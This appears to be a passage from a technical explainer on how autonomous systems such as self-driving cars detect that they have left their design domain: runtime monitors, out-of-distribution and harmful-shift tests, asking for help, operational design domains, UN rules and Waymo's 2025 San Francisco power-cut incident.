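Finally, the theorems show that a system's choices contain certain information, not that the system has beliefs in Rakow's sense. Suppose the engineers gave Ego a long table with the best action for every shift. Ego would be an automatic system that simulates nothing, but an outsider could still reconstruct the causal model from its choices. A system can therefore have a robust strategy despite poor beliefs, provided someone has put the missing knowledge into the strategy.

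### The cautious alternative

The car that always drives straight on seems to contradict all of this, because it avoids collisions with no knowledge of speeds, colours or causes. It does so at the junction as designed, on ice, among repainted cars and wherever Other starts.

The theorems do not apply to this car because they concern how a system compares with the best strategy for each domain, and the car only meets a fixed requirement, "no collision". If only avoiding collisions counts, driving on is optimal in all these domains, so the best decision doesn't depend on the domain and Richens and Everitt's second assumption fails. If the turn counts as well, the car has high regret wherever turning is safe. With the values used above, it loses 1 at every junction where all cars are fast. The car's decision also never changes, so it provides no information about the traffic.

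How much a system must know depends on how well the engineers need it to perform. If their requirement is modest, they may find one action that is good enough in every domain they care about. If they need near-optimal performance in domains that call for different actions, the system has to find out which domain it is in.

The cautious car still depends on knowledge, but its engineers have that knowledge and the car does not. They know that Ego's own lane is clear beyond the junction. A car that always drives on will hit any roadworks blocking that lane.

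### Finding the errors that caused a failure

Most errors in a model do not affect how a strategy performs, so engineers repairing a failed strategy need to find the few that do. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding these errors after a system has performed worse in its real environment than in the model it was trained on.

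The method reruns the recorded episode, replacing what happened at selected steps with what the model would have produced. If Ego collides on ice, for example, the engineers could replace the fast Other's one-tile move with the two-tile move the model predicts. The collision then disappears, so that step caused it. When several steps may be involved, the method tries them in different combinations and calculates each step's average contribution to the loss, known as its Shapley value.

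A long episode has too many combinations of steps to test, so Li and colleagues divide it into two halves and measure how much each contributes. They discard any part that contributes nothing and keep dividing the rest until they reach single steps.

In one test, an agent that plays the video game Pong scored 21 in its original environment but only 15 when its screen went blank at 15 random steps. Two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the whole six-point drop. The first didn't lead to a lost point until about step 600, so an engineer who looked only at the moments before each lost point could easily have missed it. In another game, wind cut short ten of the agent's jumps in a 1,000-step episode, and correcting two of them restored the full score.

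The search needed 28 reruns for a 100-step Pong episode and 156 for a 3,000-step one. Without the repeated halving, the same kind of analysis needed about 750 reruns for 100 steps, and it usually failed to find the cause within 5,000 reruns once episodes reached 500 steps. In a very simple grid world, the search with halving found all the planted errors in episodes of a million steps.

The method works well only if few steps are responsible and their effects are either all helpful or all harmful. If one error helps the system and another in the same block harms it equally, the two can cancel out, and the search will discard both. Li and colleagues consider this rare, because errors usually hurt a strategy optimised for the model.

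A greater obstacle is that the "real" environment in all the tests was a modified simulator, which the researchers could reset to any earlier state. Engineers can't reset a real drive, so they would first need a simulation that reproduces the failed one accurately. They would also need to generalise cautiously, because the result applies to one strategy in one episode. A blackout that did no harm in one game of Pong could make the player lose a point in the next if the ball were closer to the paddle.

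## Recognising in operation that the domain has changed too much

Counterfactual debugging finds the cause of a failure afterwards. To stop making decisions before it fails, a system has to recognise during operation that it has left its tolerated set. A monitor can raise a false alarm in a domain that the system handles well, or miss a departure by raising no alarm in a domain that the system does not tolerate. The available methods differ mainly in which of these errors they guarantee against.

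### Comparing motion with the verified model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from a model that engineers have already proved safe, and check whether the real system still behaves like it. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f. If the tank's maximum level is m, the controller may choose any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, which ensures that the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. The method has four steps:

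1. Prove that every run of the model is safe.
2. Write a formula stating that the model has at least one run that leads from one measured state to the next.
3. Use a theorem prover to reduce this formula to plain arithmetic. For the tank, the result is −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, where the plus signs mark the new values and t⁺ is the time since the last decision.
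4. During operation, insert each pair of successive measurements into the arithmetic, and start the fallback if any condition fails.

If the system starts in a state that the proof covers and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, the system is safe at every measurement. Each passing pair is a possible step of the model, so the sequence is a possible run, and all runs of the model are safe. The guarantee therefore rules out missed departures at the measured moments. It does not limit false alarms, because a failed check means only that the proof no longer applies.

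Checking the safety condition itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, would be simpler but would raise an alarm only once the tank was overflowing. Even the check above detects a deviation only after it has happened, so Mitsch and Platzer add two more monitors. A controller monitor checks each decision before it reaches the valves. A prediction monitor checks whether the decision will keep the tank safe until the next measurement, even if the water deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. Without such a limit, no guarantee is possible, because the water level could change by any amount between two measurements.

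In a simulation with a maximum level of 1 and a measurement every two seconds, the controller chose an unsafe flow after four seconds. The controller monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank. Between seconds 12 and 14, an extra inflow of 0.05 per second disturbed the tank. The model monitor detected it at second 14, when the level was 0.1 higher than predicted and the fallback still had enough room. The controller monitor alone would have missed this disturbance because the controller's decision was correct.

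With real sensors, the exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ would fail at almost every measurement. Engineers can add tolerances to the model, but they then have to prove the model safe with those tolerances, which makes the controller more cautious. If m is 1, ε is 2 and the measured level is 0.6, the exact model permits an inflow of 0.2. Mitsch and Platzer's formula permits only 0.15 if the sensor may be off by 0.05, the real inflow may exceed the command by 10% and the clock may run 5% slow.

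The checks need little computation. For four case studies, including a cruise control and a ground robot, the prover derived controller monitors in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds, as formulas of 12 to 163 operators. The monitors treat the controller as a black box, so they also work for neural networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives a monitor for a car whose position p must stay above zero. The main condition is p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity the network chooses and T is the time until its next decision. If the car is at 10 metres and decisions are half a second apart, the network may choose any velocity above −20 metres per second. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses such monitors as shields for learning agents.

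At the icy junction, a monitor of this kind would find that Other has moved one tile instead of two, and Ego could still drive straight on. But Ego's distance sensor is broken, so Ego can't evaluate the condition. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't measure everything in their model. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), engineers must still decide which variables and events the system can observe, how much history it keeps and how it represents uncertainty. They may also have to calibrate some thresholds by testing, because the formal model alone can't supply them all.

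### Testing whether inputs resemble the training data

A learned component such as an image classifier has no verified model of its inputs. Engineers often give it an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. A simple version works as follows:

1. Choose a score for how unusual an input is, such as its distance from the nearest training example.
2. Compute the score for 999 further inputs from the design-time domain, and use the tenth highest as the threshold.
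3. During operation, flag every input that scores above the threshold.

If a new input comes from the same distribution as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. This holds for any score, even a useless one, so the guarantee gives no information about missed departures. A 1% rate can also be too high in practice. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce about 360 false alarms an hour.

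Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in several settings a detector can't learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs by training only on familiar ones. Learning here means that, with enough training data, the detector's error comes as close as desired to that of the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough to make this impossible. Suppose, for example, that a detector sees only colours. In its training data, half the cars are red and half are blue. In operation, half of all vehicles are trams, which the detector should flag. The trams are all red in one town and all blue in another.

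| Detector flags | Error where trams are red | Error where trams are blue |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| red vehicles | 25% | 75% |
| blue vehicles | 75% | 25% |
| everything | 50% | 50% |

The two error rates add up to 100% for every rule, including rules that flag at random. Any detector is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the towns, although the best rule for that town is wrong only a quarter of the time. More training data would not help because none of it contains trams.

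Fang also finds practical settings in which learning is possible. For example, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and only finitely many inputs exist, a detector can flag whatever did not occur in training. The amount of data it needs depends on how varied the familiar inputs are. After 500 training examples, it will wrongly flag about 0.7% of the familiar inputs if there are 100 equally common ones, but 95% if there are 10,000. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, in which one amount of data must be enough for every case, from a weaker non-uniform kind, in which the amount can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, but the tram example does not, because no amount of data is enough there.

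### Deviations that leave the observations unchanged

At the junction, Ego can use a simple monitor that flags anything new. In the design-time domain, Ego reads either red then blue (a slow car) or blue then red (a fast car). Ego gets the second reading on tile 2, before it has to choose between turning and driving on, so an alarm would come in time. The table shows the monitor's results for the icy road and the eight earlier cases, and the last column shows what happens if Ego ignores the alarm.

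| Deviation | Other is | Readings | Alarm | Result without a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice slows the first step | fast | blue, red | no | collision |
| Colours stay swapped for two steps | slow | red, red | yes | collision |
| Colours stay swapped for two steps | fast | blue, blue | yes | missed turn |
| Colour no longer indicates speed | slow | blue, red | no | collision |
| Colour no longer indicates speed | fast | red, blue | no | missed turn |
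| Other starts on tile 5 | fast | blue, red | no | collision |
| Other starts on tile 5 | slow | red, red | yes | turn completed |
| Other starts on tile 6 | fast | blue, blue | yes | missed turn |
| Other starts on tile 6 | slow | red, red | yes | turn completed |

The monitor raises an alarm in five of the nine cases but detects only one of the four collisions. Two of its alarms are for cars that Ego would have safely turned in front of.

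Observing more cars helps Ego detect some of these deviations. If cars regularly start on tile 5, a slow one will eventually produce two red readings, although Ego may meet a fast one first. But on ice, the readings are the same as in the design-time domain, no matter how many cars Ego meets. The same is true if slow cars are now red, fast cars are blue and both are equally common.

Processing the same readings differently cannot solve this problem. A monitor's output depends only on its observations, so its chance of raising an alarm after a deviation is at most its false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between the distributions of observations in the two domains. If the two distributions are identical, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% misses the deviation 99% of the time. Ego therefore needs another source of information, such as a thermometer to help detect ice.

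### Testing whether errors have become harmful

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) monitor errors instead of inputs to avoid alarms about harmless changes. Their test needs a loss between 0 and 1 for each decision, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk is the average expected loss.

1. Choose the increase in risk that is still acceptable, for example five percentage points.
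2. Use labelled data from the design-time domain to calculate an upper confidence bound on the normal risk.
3. After each new decision whose correct answer becomes known, update a lower confidence bound on the average risk since the start of operation.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the acceptable increase.

If the average risk never rises by more than the acceptable amount, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ, however long the test runs. The observations must be independent, but the domain may change in any way and may keep changing.

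Step 3 requires a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, but an ordinary confidence bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Running a test with a 10% false-alarm rate on 20 independent batches would give an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones. Of the distortions they show, which include motion blur and added zigzag lines, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 points, though to the human eye it is arguably the least harmful. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the densest consistently did harm. A detector of unusual inputs could easily have ranked the less harmful changes above the more harmful ones.

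The test can be slow because it averages over the whole period of operation. Suppose a system has an error rate of 5% for its first 10,000 decisions, and the rate then jumps to 25%. The average exceeds 10% only after more than 3,300 further decisions, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Engineers can react faster by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. However, this no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It only ensures that the average time until the first false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, which is 100 steps for δ = 0.01. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* also finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in risk, so the mildest harmful changes take longest to detect.

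The test in that 2023 paper, like the original one, requires the correct answers. For Ego, these often become known only after the manoeuvre, and engineers can't wait for collisions before they count errors. They need a loss that increases earlier, for example when Ego passes another car with too small a gap. A loss based on speed errors would be a poor choice, because Ego can be right about a car's speed and still collide with it.

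*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing answers with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. The method sets a threshold on the estimate that separates large errors from small ones in the design-time domain, then tracks how many new inputs have estimates above it. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if small errors that the second model mistakes for large ones do not become more common in operation, which nobody can check without the answers. In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, about 2% of its alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. It would not detect the ice either, because the second model sees the same inputs as the first.

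A monitor does not need this assumption if it has the correct answers for a few inputs. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk from many inputs with predicted answers, then correct the bias using a few inputs with known answers. In an image test with one known and 15 predicted answers per step, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the known answers. A monitor with no known answers raised no alarm during the test. The improvement is modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor.

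### Certifying low error or refusing

These tests limit false alarms, but they do not guarantee that silence means safety. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, provide such a guarantee for classifiers. Their learner receives labelled examples from the design-time domain and unlabelled inputs from the application domain. It then either accepts and outputs a classifier or refuses. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

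- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate in the application domain is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the learner accepts.

One way to meet these conditions is to check how many new inputs fall where the training data don't settle the answer. Suppose a car can stop in time whenever the road's grip is above some fixed threshold. In training, it always stopped in time above 0.42 and never below 0.40, so the threshold must lie between those values. If only 0.5% of the inputs in a new town fall in this gap, any threshold that fits the training data is wrong for at most 0.5% of them, and the learner can accept. If 30% fall there, it should refuse. The learner can accept even when the new roads are far more slippery than the old ones, as long as few values fall in the gap.

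With many input variables, the gap can be hard to work with, so Klivans and colleagues also use moments, which are averages of products of the variables. The learner refuses if the low-degree moments differ noticeably between the domains. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works if the true rule always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose squared difference is small on average in the training domain. That squared difference is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, its average is small in the new domain too. The number of moments grows quickly. For 100 variables and products of up to four of them, there are about 4.6 million.

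For some kinds of rule, achieving this certainty takes much more computing time than ordinary learning. If the positive cases form an arbitrary convex region, known algorithms for learning without a shift take time roughly exponential in √d, where d is the number of variables. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that meets their two conditions needs time exponential in d itself.

Soundness also assumes that the same rule holds in both domains. If it doesn't, the guaranteed error grows with λ, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve across the two domains, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose red cars are fast in one town and slow in the other, blue cars are the reverse, and both colours are equally common in each town. Every classifier based on colour has a combined error of 100%, so the guarantee is useless. The learner may still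 accept, because the mix of colours is the same in both towns.

Completeness is a weak guarantee because it covers only inputs that haven't changed at all. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the first algorithms were allowed to refuse after even a tiny shift, and develops learners that must accept shifts up to a chosen size θ. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) presents learners that accept whole families of harmless shifts. But tolerance weakens the certificate. One bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) guarantees an error of at most 2θ + 2ε when one classifier fits both domains perfectly. With θ at 5% and ε at 1%, the certified error is 12%.

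The method now covers more kinds of model. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks with one hidden layer, which are still much simpler than the networks that drive cars. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a learner that refuses a whole domain into one that abstains on individual inputs. This would suit Ego better, because a few strange cars should not make it give up every junction in a town. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for a stronger definition of success when no classifier is perfect, so what a learner should certify in such cases is still open.

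### Comparing predicted with observed outcomes

A robot that plans with a model can use it to predict how well its task will go, then compare the prediction with what happens. If it predicts that 90% of its grasps will succeed and only six of the first ten succeed, that is evidence against its model, because six or fewer successes would occur only 1.3% of the time if the prediction were right.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call a robot's assessment of its own competence "machine self-confidence" and divide it into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning program, the quality of the model, how well the task matches the user's intent, and past experience. They work out detailed calculations only for the first two. A robot can estimate the expected outcome by simulating its task many times and comparing the results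 with a standard a person has set. But it runs these simulations in its own model, so a robot whose model omits ice will be just as confident on an icy road as on a dry one. The model-quality factor should reveal this problem, but it still lacks a detailed method.

In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) use observed outcomes to correct the model during the mission. In their simulation, an underwater robot inspects six mooring chains of a floating wind farm and cleans them where necessary. The risk of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5%, and the robot must not run out of energy. After each failed cleaning attempt, the robot updates its estimated ranges for how often such events occur, then rechecks which plans for the remaining chains meet both limits.

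| Attempt to clean the third chain | Plans that meet both limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| first | 8 of 8 | failed |
| second | 7 of 8 | failed |
| third | 5 of 8 | succeeded |

Each failure reduced the remaining energy and the estimated reliability of cleaning. If no plan had met the limits, the robot would have skipped the chain. The robot can therefore give up part of its task gradually, without a single threshold for the whole domain. Its checks use ranges instead of single estimates, which makes them less sensitive to small samples. The model's structure stays fixed, though, so the robot can learn that cleaning fails more often than expected but not that a new kind of event has become possible.

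### False alarms and missed departures

Most monitors have a threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An alarm's usefulness also depends on how rare departures are. Suppose a car makes 100,000 trips and enters a domain it cannot handle on 100 of them. The table compares three settings of a hypothetical monitor that gives one verdict per trip.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Departures detected | Departures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
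|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 98% | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the middle row, the monitor classifies 99% of all trips correctly, yet 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Moving from the first row to the second detects 30 more departures but adds 899 false alarms, or about 30 for each. Moving from the second to the third adds about 500 false alarms for each further departure detected. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if a missed departure is between 30 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio depends on the fallback, which is far less harmful for a lawnmower than for a car on a motorway.

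A second monitor can make alarms more credible. If it has the same error rates as the middle setting and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the two agree on 81 real departures and only about 10 false ones, so 89% of their joint alarms are correct. But requiring both to agree raises missed departures from 10 to 19. The errors are also unlikely to be independent if both monitors read the same colour sensor.

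## When the system should stop deciding for itself

An alarm does not settle whether a system should stop deciding for itself, because stopping carries risks too. Engineers can combine tolerated sets, decisiveness and fallbacks into one rule. A system can go on making its own decisions as long as

- every domain compatible with its observations lies in its tolerated set,
- its belief still singles out a best action, and
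- continuing is no worse than the fallback.

No published source states this rule. Its parts come from Meira-Góes and colleagues' work on tolerated deviations, Rakow's definition of decisiveness and ordinary decision theory.

Whether a system should continue depends ultimately on how it compares with the fallback. Even a system that has lost its guarantee should continue if the fallback would be worse. If a system's belief doesn't single out an action, the system can't decide for itself and needs a rule that its engineers fixed in advance, such as driving straight on.

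The requirement about compatible domains is far too strict if taken literally. Suppose Ego reads blue and then red at the junction. In the domain Ego was designed for, these readings mean a fast car from tile 4, and Ego should turn. But they also fit a fast car on ice, a fast car from tile 5, and a slow car in a town where colour no longer indicates speed. Turning causes a collision in all three cases, so under the literal requirement Ego could never turn, even at the junction it was built for. Its engineers can either weigh these deviations by their probability or exclude some of them in advance, for example by keeping Ego off icy roads.

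### How sure the system has to be

Suppose continuing causes a loss of 0 if the system is inside its design-time domain and 100 if it is outside, where it may crash. The fallback causes a loss of 2 inside, because of the delay, and 10 outside. If p is the probability that the system is inside, the average loss is 100(1 − p) for continuing and 2p + 10(1 − p) for the fallback. These are equal when 90(1 − p) = 2p, or p = 90/92, so the system should continue only if it is at least about 97.8% sure that it is inside.

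The threshold depends on the harm that the fallback prevents outside the domain (here 90) and the loss from using it needlessly (here 2). For a lawnmower that loses only 0.1 by switching off needlessly, the threshold rises to 99.9%. If stopping outside the domain were as harmful as continuing, the system should never stop.

These costs also determine whether the system should act on an alarm. In the earlier example, a car leaves its domain on one trip in 1,000. If its monitor detects 90% of departures and gives false alarms on 1% of normal trips, the car is still about 92% likely to be inside its domain after an alarm, but the 8% chance that it is outside is high enough to justify starting the fallback. With the more sensitive setting, which detects 98% of departures but gives false alarms on 5% of normal trips, the chance of being outside after an alarm is only 1.9%, so the car would do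 better on average to ignore the alarm and drive on.

The weak point is p. If the true world is missing from the system's list of possible worlds, p can be close to 1 at the very time the system should stop deciding for itself.

### Operational design domains

In automated driving, engineers and regulators mostly exclude deviations in advance by specifying an operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for UN guidance, defines this as the conditions under which an automated driving feature is designed to operate. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system issues a request. At level 4, the system must perform this fallback itself, and at level 5, the ODD covers all conditions a human driver could manage. According to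 an official text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, systems at levels 3 to 5 can by definition manage every situation "reasonably expected" within their ODD without further driver input.

The 2023 standard ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Ego's ODD might allow dry two-lane roads in daylight, with oncoming cars that start no further away than tile 4. The last condition restates one of Ego's hard beliefs as a limit on where people may use the car.

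An ODD can also have legal force. In California, a manufacturer must state the ODD when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) by the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it must approve any larger area in advance. In 2022, the ODD for Waymo's driverless taxis covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and further parts of northern and southern California in November 2025.

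### What a list of conditions misses

An ODD is the engineers' statement of where the system should work, while the tolerated set contains the deviations under which it does work. Either can include cases the other leaves out. For example, Ego copes with a start on tile 6, which its ODD would exclude.

The more dangerous error in listing the conditions a system may operate in is to include too much. A list that gives a separate range for each condition also allows every combination of conditions within those ranges. A car may be able to stop in time on a flat, wet road or a dry, steep hill, but not on a wet, steep hill. Engineers can add exceptions, but only for combinations they have thought of.

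A permitted road type can also contain situations that the list does not mention. In November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that Waymo had to leave the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". Excluding all freeways is broader than necessary, since most stretches have no roadworks, but a car can follow that rule without first recognising roadworks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, reporting that as the company expands to 15 US cities and more, its cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for.

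A condition on the list is also little use if the system can't check it. "No ice" keeps Ego safe only if Ego, or someone responsible for it, can find out whether the road is icy. An ODD describes the surroundings of one vehicle, so it normally doesn't include how many other vehicles in the fleet are in difficulty at the same time.

### Duties on leaving the domain

SAE J3016 calls the goal of a fallback a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The manoeuvre that leads to this state is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The new UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition".

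Those rules exist in two versions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because two international agreements govern vehicle standards. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the framework on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A working group has already asked for permission to revise both versions, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

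SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a vehicle that has left its operational design domain (ODD) must aim to stop in a safe location while obeying traffic rules. According to further proposed guidance, listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it must do so or what the final state must be. Under this guidance, the vehicle would be expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, though how it does so would depend on the situation and the vehicle.

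This flexibility is sensible because no single manoeuvre is safest everywhere, but it makes the quality of the stop hard to supervise. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft, points out that the draft required a report when a vehicle failed to reach the condition, but not when the vehicle reached it in an unsafe place, a term the draft left undefined. GlobalAutoRegs records that negotiators amended the fallback requirements again before the June vote.

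### Asking for help

A system can also ask a person what to do and then carry on. Deciding when to ask is difficult, because a system that always asks is not autonomous and one that asks too rarely may cause a disaster before it asks.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised learning agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a strategy known to be safe. At each step the agent does the following:

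1. It updates the probability of each model of the world in light of its observations.
2. It collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β, and finds the strategy with the best worst-case value among them.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
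4. If the mentor's value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

The cost example has two models, "inside" and "outside", and the fallback is one of the agent's own actions. With β at 0.95, an agent that is 97% sure it is inside disregards the other model and continues, although the fallback has the lower average cost. With β at 0.99, an agent that is 98.5% sure considers both models and starts the fallback, although continuing has the lower average cost. So β acts as the threshold here, and the engineers must set it to about 0.978 for the agent to always choose the action with the lower average cost.

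Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event in a suitably chosen class, engineers can set β so that the agent very probably never causes the event unless the mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to specify the event, so this could cover a kind of accident that the engineers never imagined. However, the proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. That assumption is mild if the agent includes every computable model, but such an agent is impossible to run in practice.

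Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) take a non-Bayesian approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning an irreparable mistake, and the system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T steps. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations: in situation x, replacing the mentor's action with the one the mentor would take in situation x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

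Even so, they prove that a system that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would cause none. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 equal sections between 0 and 1, two possible actions and L = 1, a system that asks 1,000 times has advice for at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but about 450,000 of the system's actions will be wrong, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about 1 in 77,000.

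Success becomes possible if the mentor's strategy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues mostly follows the strategies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. This second trigger works like an out-of-distribution detector, but it takes the proposed action into account. For example, if the mentor has only driven straight on at similar junctions, the algorithm may drive on without asking but must ask before turning.

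The system's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks a question both fall to zero as the number of steps, T, grows, but they can fall slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a system that describes each situation with one number would ask roughly 100,000 questions in a million steps, and one that uses ten numbers would ask roughly 720,000.

Neither theory covers a mentor who is busy. In both, the answer arrives within the same step, however many other systems are asking.

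### Degrees of autonomy

Connor Basich and colleagues, who have worked on competence-aware systems since 2020, give a robot several levels of autonomy instead of a choice between deciding and stopping. The robot may act alone, act while a person watches and can intervene, ask for approval first, or leave the action to the person. It chooses a level for each action in each situation by weighing the person's time against the probability that the person would object. If a request for approval carries a penalty of 1, an intervention carries a penalty of 20, and nothing else is penalized, the robot should ask unless the chance of an intervention is below 5%.

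The robot learns these chances from approvals, refusals and interventions. Its competence in a situation is the level of autonomy that would be best if it already knew how the person would respond. A delivery robot might cross quiet streets alone but ask before opening a heavy door. If the person's responses to the same situation seem inconsistent, a later version looks for a feature that would explain them, such as the door's weight. It can choose only from features the robot already records.

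Learning from a person's approvals suits the comparison with the fallback, because whether the robot should act or fall back can differ from one action to the next. But the robot learns what the person would permit, which is the right standard only if the person recognises the danger. A long record of approvals in familiar conditions also reveals little about a new domain, where the robot may need to ask far more often.

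### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some waited in already congested streets.

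Waymo (2026), in a filing to the state regulator, gave a more detailed account. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. |
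| about 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| about 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late. |
| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of incidents with driverless cars reach their peak. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, and one car can stop several times. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared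 with six on the Saturday before.

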